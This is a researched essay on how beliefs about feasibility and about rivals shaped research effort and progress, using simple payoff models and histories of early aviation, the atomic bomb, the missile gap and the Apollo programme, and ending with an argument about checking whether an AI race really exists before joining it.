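# How Perceived Feasibility and Competitive Pressure Affect Research Effort and Progress on Hard Technical Goals

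## How beliefs about feasibility and rivals can change research effort

People decide whether to work on a hard technical goal, or fund the work, based on whether they believe anyone can reach it and whether somebody else is about to. These beliefs can move money and careers even when they are wrong. Questions about feasibility and rivals have come up over aircraft, the atomic bomb, superconductors and, repeatedly since the 1950s, artificial intelligence, which has gone through several "AI winters", periods of sharply reduced funding and interest.

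Perceived feasibility is how likely people think it is that someone can reach a goal with the means and time available. Competitive pressure is the belief that a rival may get there first and that coming second would be harmful. Research effort is the people, money, equipment and hours that go into a goal. Progress is measurable movement towards the goal, which more effort doesn't guarantee. For example, a ministry can double its research budget in a year and be no nearer to its goal.

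A public claim, such as an expert's magazine article saying that a machine cannot work, changes research effort only if engineers or funders come to believe it and act on it. Even then, it changes the result only if progress depends on the kind of effort they add or withdraw.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Suppose a lab must spend 10 to look for a result worth 100 to it. Working alone, it has a 5% chance of success. If nine other labs take up the same problem, and all ten share tools and train students whom the others can hire, its chance rises to 20%. The lab's expected gain is 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5 if it works alone and 0.20 × 100 − 10 = 10 if the others join. The same is true for every lab, so each does best by doing what it expects the others to do. If they all expect the others to stay away, nobody finds anything, but if they all expect the others to join, two of the ten succeed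 on average. A lab that is unsure, and puts a probability q on all nine others joining rather than none, has an expected gain of 15q − 5, so it should join if q is above one third.

The goal is equally hard in both outcomes. However, beliefs about other labs affect the lab's decision only if its chance of success is below the break-even point of 10% when it works alone and above 10% when every lab joins. With a 12% chance alone, it would go ahead whatever the others did. With only an 8% chance when every lab joins, it would expect to lose money even if they all did.

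The sociologist Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), where he described a false belief that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the belief true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their savings from a sound bank, and the bank fails. Anyone who spread the rumour can then point to the failure as proof, and Merton called the result a "reign of error". He contrasted this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit.

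Beliefs can affect when a research goal is reached, but not whether it is physically possible. Whether a wing of a given size can lift a man at a given speed doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but whether anyone builds the wing this decade depends on who thinks it worth trying. Pessimists can therefore delay a machine that is possible, but enthusiasts cannot build one that physics rules out, such as a perpetual-motion engine.

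Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tightened Merton's idea with a test and a condition. The test is whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different and everything else the same. The condition is that at least some of the people involved misread what happened and think their belief just reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because other drivers do, but they know this, so Biggs does not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. By the same standard, ten labs that all understand the sum above are stuck in a bad convention. Their situation becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy once they take the absence of results as evidence that the goal is physically impossible.

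Biggs also reviewed how often such prophecies occur, and the findings weaken Merton's own example. Runs did force some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily. But economic historians who studied the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's parable, found that the banks that failed already differed financially from those that survived. There was little sign that runs often destroyed solvent banks. When a bank failed after people expected it to, the expectation may have been correct rather than the cause of the failure.

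Beliefs about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. Merton described two nations convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each responds to the other's moves with what it regards as defence, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. Biggs explains why people act on such beliefs before checking them. A depositor who empties an account at a sound bank loses little, while one who waits at an unsound bank may lose everything, so even a doubtful rumour is reason enough to withdraw. A research director who hears that a rival is close faces a similar choice. A crash programme against a nonexistent rival wastes money, but ignoring a real one may mean losing to it. If the supposed rival learns of the crash programme and starts its own, it becomes a real rival.

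### When doubt draws people in

Merton mentioned the opposite case only in a footnote. He called it a "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes behaviour in a way that makes the prediction fail. Declaring a problem impossible can have this effect by provoking researchers to try it, because refuting a famous expert earns more credit than solving a problem that everybody thought soluble.

It can also clear the field. In the example of the ten labs, company helped. Suppose instead that the whole 100 goes to whichever lab finishes first. Even if it were certain that one of ten equal labs would succeed, each would have a one-in-ten chance of the prize and would expect merely to recover its costs. A lab that had the problem to itself and a 15% chance would expect to gain 5. Such a lab has every reason to be glad that the others think the goal hopeless. (Economists have built formal models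 of research races on this winner-takes-all assumption since 1979.)

### Powered flight, 1899–1909

The early history of the aeroplane contains most of these responses. The best-known doubter was Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901), he argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so the larger machine flies worse. He thought that carrying even one man would take "some new metal or some new force", but he did not go so far as to call flight impossible. He was gloomier in an essay of October 1903, reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906), where he asked whether inventors might one day have to "give up all attempts to grapple with it", as mathematicians had given up squaring the circle. He also thought that a pilot who stopped in mid-air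 would drop like a dead weight, and he recommended airships instead. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* later quoted his most categorical statement, that he considered it demonstrated that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry men long distances through the air.

The scaling law is correct, but it holds only between machines of the same design, as Newcomb conceded when Alexander Graham Bell raised the point, and a designer can change the design. Wilbur Wright had an answer to the objection about stopping three years before Newcomb's essay. In a September 1900 letter that appears in Smithsonian Education's *The Wrights Write*, he told his father that once a pilot had a machine under proper control, a dead motor would mean "simply a slow descent & safe landing".

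Newcomb's argument did apply to one project. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown a steam-driven model in 1896 and, according to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, believed he needed only to enlarge it to carry a man. Under the scaling law, enlarging it would make flight harder. The US Army gave him $50,000, and *Rebuilding a Reputation*, a history of the Smithsonian's recovery from the affair, puts the full cost at $73,000. On 7 October 1903 the machine slid off its catapult into the Potomac River. On 8 December its rear wings folded and it fell in again. Photographs suggest the wings were too weak to hold their shape, though Langley blamed the launching gear. The Army refused him another $25,000 and judged that a useful machine "on these lines" would still take experts years of work.

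Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, flew a powered machine in North Carolina nine days after the second crash. Their best flight that day lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown* (Kelly, 1955), by their authorised biographer, reports that Orville recalled spending less than $1,000 in cash over more than three years, all of it the brothers' own money. They had turned down money from Octave Chanute, an engineer who had surveyed the whole field, because accepting it would have led them to neglect their business.

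The Wrights began working on flight before either of Newcomb's articles came out, so the articles' pessimism can't have spurred them to start. Wilbur asked the Smithsonian for literature in May 1899, and the brothers were testing a glider in 1900. There is better evidence that the open field attracted them. On 3 September 1900 Wilbur described flight to his father as "almost the only great problem" that a multitude of investigators had not already worked over to the point where further progress was very difficult.

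Wilbur Wright did not need much confidence to begin. He thought flight was possible, but three weeks later he wrote that he had no strong expectation of solving it "at the present time or possibly any time", and he regarded the trip as a holiday. Perceived feasibility matters less when an attempt is cheap and enjoyable. In the earlier example, a lone lab with a 5% chance of success loses 5 on average if the attempt costs 10, but gains 4 if it costs 1. Langley needed $50,000, so he also needed the Army to believe in him.

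People then took years to believe that the Wrights had flown. By October 1905 the brothers were flying 24 miles at a stretch over a cow pasture outside Dayton, beside a public road and an electric railway, and the local papers printed almost nothing. "We just didn't believe it," a former Dayton city editor told Kelly. Kelly put much of the blame on Newcomb and other scientists, whose articles editors had read. His explanation is plausible, but he was defending the brothers against the charge of secrecy, and the editor he quotes named no scientist.

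Competition with the Wrights raised research effort in Europe before Europeans believed in the brothers' results, but it produced little progress for four years. Reports of the Wrights' gliding, and a lecture by Chanute in 1903, stirred the French to compete. According to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly*, the French misread the design, failed to match the gliding and concluded that the Wrights had achieved nothing significant. They thought of the aeroplane as a winged motor car and neglected control in the air. No European machine stayed up for a full minute until November 1907.

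On 8 August 1908 Wilbur flew two circuits of a racecourse near Le Mans in front of a sceptical crowd. According to *He Flies*, an account of that day, the French aviator Louis Blériot said that "Monsieur Wright has us all in his hands", and Archdeacon, who had been one of the loudest doubters, made public amends. Wilbur made more than a hundred flights in France in the following months, and European builders began to catch up on control in 1909. In Britain the Short brothers, who were balloon-makers, founded the country's first aeroplane manufacturer in 1908. After building two unsuccessful machines of their own, they obtained a licence in February 1909 to build six Wright aeroplanes, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Earliest Overseas Aviation Companies*.

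### Separating a belief from the facts behind it

There are several reasons to question whether doubt deprived the field of support and a demonstration restored it, though the story seems to show this when told in that order. The same reasons apply to nearly every similar case.

Bad results can cause both pessimism and funding cuts. Newcomb's essay of October 1903 opens with Langley's first crash, and the Army refused to provide more money after the second. The crashes are enough to explain both the experts' pessimism and the loss of funding, so this sequence doesn't show that the pessimism stopped the funding. Accounts of the AI winters have the same problem.

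Research effort can also affect beliefs about feasibility. In 1894, a four-ton steam machine built by the inventor Hiram Maxim briefly lifted off its rails. Maxim never followed up the experiment, and Newcomb counted this as evidence against flight. The ten idle labs would similarly misread their own inactivity as evidence that the goal was unreachable.

The surge in aeronautical patents seems to have begun before Wilbur Wright's 1908 flights at Le Mans. In *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918*, the economist Peter Meyer (2025) reports preliminary counts from about 14,000 patents. Filings grew by 5–7% a year up to 1905, about as fast as patents in general, and then more than quadrupled between 1907 and 1910. The surge started in 1906, mainly among people already in the field, and many newcomers began filing from 1907. A wave of new aeroplane firms did begin in 1908, but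 the shift from balloons to fixed wings was sharpest in 1903–05, when few people knew of the Wrights' success.

Wilbur Wright's flights at Le Mans explain at most part of the boom, because other demonstrations came first. According to The Space Review, Alberto Santos-Dumont won a French prize in November 1906 for the first flight of over 100 metres, beating Blériot, who was already building aeroplanes. In the United States, Glenn Curtiss flew almost a mile on 4 July 1908, five weeks before Le Mans (Smithsonian Magazine's *1908 The Year the Airplane Went Public*).

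Even that part does not measure the effect of belief alone, because people gained know-how along with proof that flight was possible. The crowd at Le Mans learned that controlled flight could be done, and the builders among them also saw something of how to do it, including banked turns instead of the flat, dangerous ones Europeans were making. The Shorts got a working design with their licence. Meyer (2013), in *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention*, attributes the industry's quick start in several countries largely to public information that nobody owned.

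Accounts of early aeronautics are mostly about the people who succeeded. Most of those who entered the field in 1908–10 seem to have filed a patent or two and disappeared. Of the people who entered between 1880 and 1899, 23.5% now have an entry in Wikidata, the database that links Wikipedia's articles across languages, compared with 10.8% of those who entered in 1906–10. Meyer acknowledges that the earlier group may simply have done more that was worth remembering. Still, someone who learns the period from biographies will often read about the Wrights and hardly ever about the people who ignored the experts with equal confidence and failed.

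Finally, extra effort may do nothing for a goal that depends on some other advance. Maxim fitted his flying machine with two 180-horsepower engines, but the National Park Service's historians conclude that he contributed little, because power was the only essential element he had. Nobody had solved control, above all control of roll. The Wrights worked on that and left the motor for later, since Wilbur trusted that the car industry's search for lighter and stronger petrol engines would supply what he needed. Carmakers were doing that work for their own reasons, so more money for flying machines in the mid-1890s would probably not have sped it up much.

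The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a belief is to change the belief and leave the facts alone. Biggs describes experiments in which researchers told teachers that certain pupils, actually chosen at random, had unusual promise. Under the most favourable conditions, those pupils later scored about a third of a standard deviation above the others on IQ tests. In another experiment, users of a music site saw a reversed popularity ranking. The least popular songs gained popularity and the most popular lost it, although the very best songs slowly recovered. Such effects are real but mostly moderate, and underlying quality eventually regains its influence.

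Nobody can assign beliefs about a bomb or a Moon landing to governments at random, so for large technical goals the evidence has to come from history. Four questions keep its parts separate:

1. What did people believe? The people who matter most here are those who controlled the money or did the work, and they may not have agreed with the experts in the newspapers.
2. Was it true? False beliefs are especially informative. If a rival was not in fact ahead, the rival's lead cannot explain what people did next.
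3. Did effort change, in money or people that someone counted, and did it change after the belief rather than before?
4. Did progress change, compared with the counterfactual, that is, with what would have happened without the claim or the rival?

The last two questions can have different answers within a single case. The Army's refusal in 1903 ended Langley's project but did not delay the first flight, because the Wrights had never depended on the Army. Disbelief in the Wrights probably did slow progress in Europe, where builders dismissed their working machine and continued for several years with machines that barely left the ground.

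## The atomic bomb, the missile gap and the Moon landing, 1933–1969

Atomic energy, like flight, had an eminent doubter. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Today in Science History quotes the remark from the next day's Times. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which a machine fired protons at atoms. Very few protons hit a nucleus, so the machine consumed far more energy than it released. He was right about the methods of 1933, but he also said, wrongly, that scientists were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

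Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Nazi Germany that spring, read a report of Rutherford's speech in London. By his own account, it set him thinking, and he saw a way round the problem as he crossed a street. Atomic nuclei repel protons but not neutrons, which have no electric charge. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and a large enough mass would keep the process going without any machine. Szilard told this story in two versions, according to the BBC's *A Point of View*, so the details are uncertain. He had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs the year before, and Rutherford's dismissal was probably only part of what drew him in.

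Szilard could not interest anyone else. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. Szilard wanted £2,000 to build apparatus and pay somebody to test all 92 elements in turn. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed.

In the years that followed, physicists had good reasons for doubt apart from Rutherford's pessimism. Szilard knew of no element that behaved as he needed. His favourite candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong, and his 1934 patent relied partly on particles that nobody had observed. More money might not have helped, since Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium in 1934 by bombarding it with neutrons but did not realise what they had done. On 21 December 1938 Szilard gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent in secret, asking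 to withdraw it. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons made uranium split, or undergo fission. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter by telegram.

### Secrecy, 1939–40

The discovery of fission made a chain reaction seem much more plausible, though physicists still disagreed about how plausible. Fermi, who had by then fled to Columbia University in New York, called it a remote possibility and put the chance at ten per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on chain reactions so that Germany would not learn from their work.

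In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart reconstructed what happened from letters and interviews. Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date to protect their claim to priority but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. By early April 1939 the main American groups had agreed, two leading British physicists had promised support, and Niels Bohr had gone along despite his doubts. Frédéric Joliot's French group, the only one yet to agree, refused.

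Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. A largely false belief about rivals also helped to defeat the plan. The French feared that others would publish first and leave them struggling to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the same question, and Fermi had written to Joliot as if this were so. Weart found that only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment, and it had offered to wait.

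On 22 April 1939, the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote to their Ministry of Education and War Office. The Soviet Academy of Sciences received letters about uranium at about the same time, though their connection to the French paper is less certain. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, German Army Ordnance took over fission research on 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, and used its power to release physicists from military service to work on it.

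American physicists eventually censored themselves. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Weart dates Breit's proposal to about June 1940, while the official American history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, puts it in April. The censorship was complete within weeks of Breit's letters, and the government played no part in it.

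Secrecy may have slowed the Germans. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement later in 1940 but got it wrong. They turned instead to a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but even with a working reactor, Germany would still have been far from a bomb, and its leaders had other reasons for not building one.

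### How the estimate fell from tons to a kilogram

Early warnings to the White House about a possible German bomb at first led to very little funding or research. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped prepare. Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of a government physics laboratory, and it promised $6,000. Szilard recalled that nobody in the United States did any chain-reaction experiments between June 1939 and April 1940. Later in 1940 Briggs dissolved a technical subcommittee at its first meeting. He explained that if the government spent half a million dollars and the work failed, Congress might investigate, and it would be awkward to have relied on advisers who were foreigners or recent citizens. In November 1940 Columbia received a contract for $40,000.

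Briggs's caution was reasonable if a bomb was impractical, as most physicists then believed. They pictured a bomb containing many tons of natural uranium. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, considered using only uranium-235, a rare form that makes up less than 1% of the natural metal. They estimated in a short memorandum that about a kilogram would be enough, and that industry could separate that much. Their figure was much too low, but even many times that amount would fit in an aircraft, so the error did not affect their main conclusion.

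The memorandum led the British government to set up a secret committee, code-named MAUD, under Thomson. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible and could be ready by the end of 1943, in time to affect the war. The findings went to Washington, where Briggs locked the papers in his safe. Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, flew to the United States in August and pressed American scientists to act. On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, explained the British conclusions to Roosevelt, who approved a large effort to find out whether a bomb could be built.

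The order of events helps separate the effect of fear of a rival from the effect of perceived feasibility. American officials had known about the possible German threat for two years but spent little on a bomb until they had an estimate that made it look achievable within the war. The separation is imperfect because fear had also grown after Germany defeated France in June 1940, and by late 1941 American entry into the war looked more likely. Still, the increase in fear after the fall of France did not by itself lead officials to commit serious money, and fear would have been enough only if they had already believed the weapon could work.

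### Two decisions in 1942

In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. It would also have taken labour and raw materials that the rest of the arms industry needed. Research on reactors continued on a small scale.

The US Army took charge of the American programme, which became known as the Manhattan Project, in the same summer. Like the Germans, the Americans expected a bomb to take several years, but the two governments differed over how much time they had and how they saw their rival. German leaders needed weapons that would help them soon, while American leaders expected a long war and feared that Germany, where scientists had discovered fission, might be ahead. In its peak year the Manhattan Project cost about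 0.4% of American GDP.

Events supported the German estimate. The Americans, with a much larger economy and no bombs falling on their factories, tested their first weapon on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. When German nuclear physicists interned in England heard about Hiroshima in August, some at first refused to believe it, which suggests they had felt little competitive pressure from the Americans. If German leaders had known what the Americans were building, they might have decided differently, but they would still have been short of labour and materials.

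American fears of a German atomic bomb were reasonable in 1941, when the German Army was funding uranium research and had not yet decided how far to take it. After June 1942, they were an example of a false gap, a mistaken belief that a rival is ahead or is racing at all. By late 1944, some scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb, had good evidence that the fears were mistaken.

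Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team there, concluded that his work no longer had a purpose, so he asked to leave and returned to Britain. He was the only scientist to resign from the project for this reason, and the security authorities made him conceal it from his colleagues. According to Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, they threatened him with deportation. Secrecy may therefore have kept others from following him. But Rotblat's colleagues could learn about the German failure too, and he recalled that those who stayed most often said they did so out of scientific curiosity, to see whether the calculations were right. Others wanted to shorten the war with Japan. In July 1945 about 70 project scientists signed Szilard's petition against using the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender, but it never reached President Truman.

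So the fear that had started the project was no longer necessary to keep it going. By 1944 the United States had built the factories, and thousands of people had worked on the problem for years. They could see that they were close, so perceived feasibility was higher than ever, and most of the money had already been spent. Correcting the false belief in 1941 or 1942 would probably have changed much more than correcting it in 1944.

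### The Soviet bomb

Censorship kept American fission research secret, but other physicists could still notice that the papers had stopped. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched the journals for recent articles on fission and, according to the Linda Hall Library, found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that all three countries must be working on a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, he wrote first to the physicist Igor Kurchatov and, when he got no answer, to Stalin.

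Flyorov was right about the Americans and the British, and partly right about the Germans. But the silence could also have occurred because many physicists had moved to radar and other war work. His letter was not the only warning, as Soviet agents in Britain had already obtained the MAUD findings in 1941. In April 1943 the Soviet government set up a laboratory under Kurchatov. The Americans were racing a German project that had already been cut back, and in doing so they had helped create a real rival in the Soviet Union.

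The bombing of Hiroshima was then a feasibility demonstration, a public result showing that a goal can be reached. Officials no longer had to worry, as Briggs had, about spending a fortune on something that might be impossible. Later in August 1945, Stalin created a committee with sweeping powers to build a Soviet bomb. Many former Manhattan Project scientists argued that secrecy was now pointless because there was "no secret to be kept", a phrase quoted in Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*.

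Proof that a bomb worked did not make building one quick. The historian Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that no later country has built a bomb in less time than the three and a half years the Americans took. The Soviet Union had begun the physics during the war and had spies inside the Manhattan Project, but it still needed four years from Hiroshima. The proof increased research effort at once, but progress still depended on uranium and industrial capacity. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, partly because an American-led trust controlled 97% of the known supply, and much of its industry was in ruins.

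The Americans expected it to take longer. Gordin collected their forecasts, some of which appear below with the dates they imply.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960–65, probably nearer 1965 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | About 1947 |
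| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. All these forecasters except Vandenberg, who soon changed his guess to five years, expected it later than that, and Groves, who knew the most secrets, made the largest error. He knew about the uranium trust and thought poorly of Soviet engineers. He was right that uranium and industry would be the main obstacles, but he did not allow for how far Stalin would go to overcome them, by sacrificing civilian needs and seizing factories in eastern Europe. The physicists' forecasts were closer partly by luck, because they concentrated on the physics, which was the easier part.

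Gordin also found that forecasters meant different things by "having" a bomb, such as knowing how to build one, testing one for the first time, or holding a usable stockpile. Many gave the same answer, "five years", which hid these differences and made the forecast look more reliable than it was. People who gave that answer in 1945 were often still giving it in 1948.

The surprise led Truman to direct in January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, go ahead. The Americans had underestimated a real rival, and when they found out, they increased their effort too.

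### The missile gap

In the following decade, American intelligence made the opposite mistake. Between 1954 and 1957 it forecast hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the US Air Force expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. The M-4 bomber caused the most alarm in 1956, but the Soviet Union had only about 30 of them and built 93 in all.

Missiles then replaced bombers as the main worry. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and on 4 October it used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later a panel advising President Eisenhower warned in the secret Gaither Report that the United States was falling behind. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA were forecasting several hundred Soviet ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost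 certainly by 1960–61, with thousands to follow. With that many missiles, the Soviet Union might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate.

The forecasts strongly affected people who believed them. Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, and worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there. He and another young economist did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect it. He later said the concentration on a single problem was very like that of the Manhattan Project.

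In 1961 new intelligence showed that the forecasts had been far too high. Ellsberg recalled that it identified four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about 40 in operation. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had falsely boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The boast helped him as long as Americans believed it, because a country that seems to have hundreds of missiles can deter attack without paying for them.

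Some on the American side also stood to gain from the higher estimates. The Air Force, which would receive many of the new missiles, had given higher estimates than the Army and Navy. In the 1940s, it had similarly expected a Soviet atomic bomb sooner than the Navy had. John F. Kennedy attacked the Republicans over the missile gap in the 1960 election, and historians still disagree about how much he believed in it.

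The United States kept building missiles after discovering that there was no gap, and by 1967 it had just over 1,000 ICBMs. The new estimate was so secret that even many people with high clearances could not see it, although a Pentagon official announced in October 1961 that the United States was well ahead. As with the atomic bomb, the government had made most of its large commitments before it learned of its mistake.

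It is harder to say how much the false gap sped up the invention of the missile itself. The first American ICBM test took place on 11 June 1957, before the successful Soviet test and nearly five months before the Gaither Report. It failed, but a full-range test succeeded in November 1958. Engineers must have been working on the missile for years before the first test, so the missile gap can't explain why the United States began to develop ICBMs. It may explain why the country built so many so quickly.

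### Sputnik and Apollo

Sputnik also started a civilian contest, in which the Soviets really did lead at first. Eisenhower had intelligence that a Soviet launch was coming and was less alarmed than the public. On 6 December 1957 the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed on live television. Congress created NASA, the civilian space agency, the next year, but Eisenhower did not commit the country to an all-out race. Kennedy did so on 25 May 1961, when he proposed landing a man on the Moon before the decade ended. Six weeks earlier, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had become the first person in space.

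The largest increase in effort followed Kennedy's decision to attempt a Moon landing, more than three years after Sputnik. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports that NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or from about 0.9% to 4.4% of federal spending. In the mid-1960s the agency received over 0.7% of GDP. The Apollo programme alone peaked at about 0.4%, the same share as the Manhattan Project. The number of contractor employees working for NASA rose from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965.

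When Kennedy spoke, the Soviet Union was ahead in space and had bigger rockets, but it had no approved programme to land a person on the Moon. It approved one in 1964, after the Americans had spent three years and many billions of dollars on theirs. The American programme helped to turn the Soviet Union into a competitor for the Moon landing. The Soviet Moon rocket failed in all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972.

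Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline. The Moon programme then shrank quickly, unlike the missile programme. NASA's share of federal spending had fallen to 1.92% in 1970 and stayed between 0.75% and 1% from 1975 to the end of the century. Much of the programme's purpose had been to get there first, so the Americans had less reason to keep funding it once they had done so.

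Supporters of large research programmes often cite Apollo as proof that such spending makes the whole economy more productive. This is hard to test because NASA did not choose contractors at random. It looked for firms that already had promising technology, and those firms might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley dealt with the problem by using the rival's technology instead of NASA's choices:

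1. They took declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme after Sputnik and listed the technologies that spaceflight required.
2. They searched American patents from before 1958 for those technologies, to see which industries in which counties already specialised in them.
3. They compared these places and industries with others before and after the space race began, using data on manufacturing from 1947 to 1992.

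The two groups had grown similarly before the space race, but the space industries grew much faster afterwards. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), the economists put the gain at 35–50% in measures such as employment and capital. The growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and firms became larger but not much more productive. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), the final version of the study, describes the economic effects as "only modest".

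These figures cover manufacturing, and the economists acknowledged in an earlier draft that the estimates probably miss some benefits, such as those from research at universities and NASA's own centres or from ideas that spread abroad. Corrado, Grassi and colleagues (2023), in *The macroeconomic spillovers from space activity*, used a model of the whole economy and found a more favourable result, with the benefits to growth peaking between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. Their method can capture nationwide effects that a comparison of counties may miss, but it depends more on the model's assumptions. Kantor and Whalley's evidence is stronger for the places and industries they studied, because they had a comparison group that shows what happened without the spending.

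Kantor argued that Apollo combined existing ideas and sped up their development without adding much fundamental knowledge. If he is right, Apollo was the kind of goal that more money could speed up. Kennedy's engineers had enormous problems to solve, but unlike Maxim with his flying machine, they already knew that the basic method worked, since rockets could reach orbit and a person could survive there.

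### Did false gaps bring dangerous weapons forward?

Haydn Belfield, who studies extreme risks from technology, argued in 2022 that the atomic bomb and the missile gap were both mistaken races with terrible results. Scientists who believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy urged their government to start crash programmes and then worked on them. In his view, this mainly brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and ICBMs by around five years. He worried that people concerned about AI might make the same mistake over a supposed Chinese project, and advised them to check that a race exists before joining it.

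Belfield gives the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s as another example of this mistake. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, they cheated on it themselves, on a larger scale than any country before or since.

Belfield gives two main reasons for his estimate of a decade's delay to the atomic bomb. A peacetime Congress would have been reluctant to spend 0.4% of GDP on an unproven weapon, and the Soviet Union could not have copied a project that did not exist. Both are plausible, and Briggs's fear of an investigation over half a million dollars supports the first. Belfield also suggests that international control might have had a better chance if the delay had lasted until after Stalin's death in March 1953.

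A much shorter delay is also plausible. By 1939 the main facts about fission were in print, and the French paper had prompted official interest in at least two countries. By July 1941 British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible, and Britain had begun its own project. The United States was at war with Japan from December 1941, so it would have had a use for the weapon even without a German threat. Britain tested a bomb in 1952 despite a strained peacetime economy, although by then it knew that one would work. Nobody knows whether it would have paid for the attempt without that knowledge, so the estimates of a decade and of two or three years are both only informed guesses.

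Belfield's figure of five years for missiles, which is based on when the Soviet Union began its own build-up, is less well supported. The American missile was already in flight tests before the alarm over a missile gap began, and both countries also wanted large rockets for space. The false alarm probably sped up the deployment of hundreds of missiles more than the development of the missile itself. The earlier deployment still mattered, because a large force on one side gives the other a reason to build.

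Belfield chose the two episodes as illustrations and does not claim that they are typical. They can show that false gaps happen and do harm, but not how often a supposed race turns out to be false. The Soviet test of 1949 revealed the opposite error. Policy on demobilisation and diplomacy depended on how long the American monopoly would last, and most of the people responsible thought they had more time than they did. Distrusting every warning about a rival would have made that error worse.

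The disagreement depends on how much harm a crash programme itself does. Suppose that losing to a real rival would do 20 units of harm, and that a crash programme would prevent this but do 1 unit of harm through its cost. The programme is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival is real is above 5%. Belfield argues that the programme does more harm than that, because it hastens a dangerous weapon. If the harm is 5 units, the chance has to be above 25%. A government that puts the chance at 10% should therefore race if the programme does 1 unit of harm, but not if it does 5.

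Knowing the truth would help the government in both cases. If the chance is 10%, a government that could find out first would need to race only one time in ten. Its expected harm would fall from 1 unit to 0.1 in the first case and from 2 units to 0.5 in the second. Finding out first is the strongest part of Belfield's advice, and it holds even if his estimates of the delay are wrong. For AI, he suggests monitoring computing equipment, government budgets and whether leading researchers stop publishing, the kind of clue Flyorov noticed.

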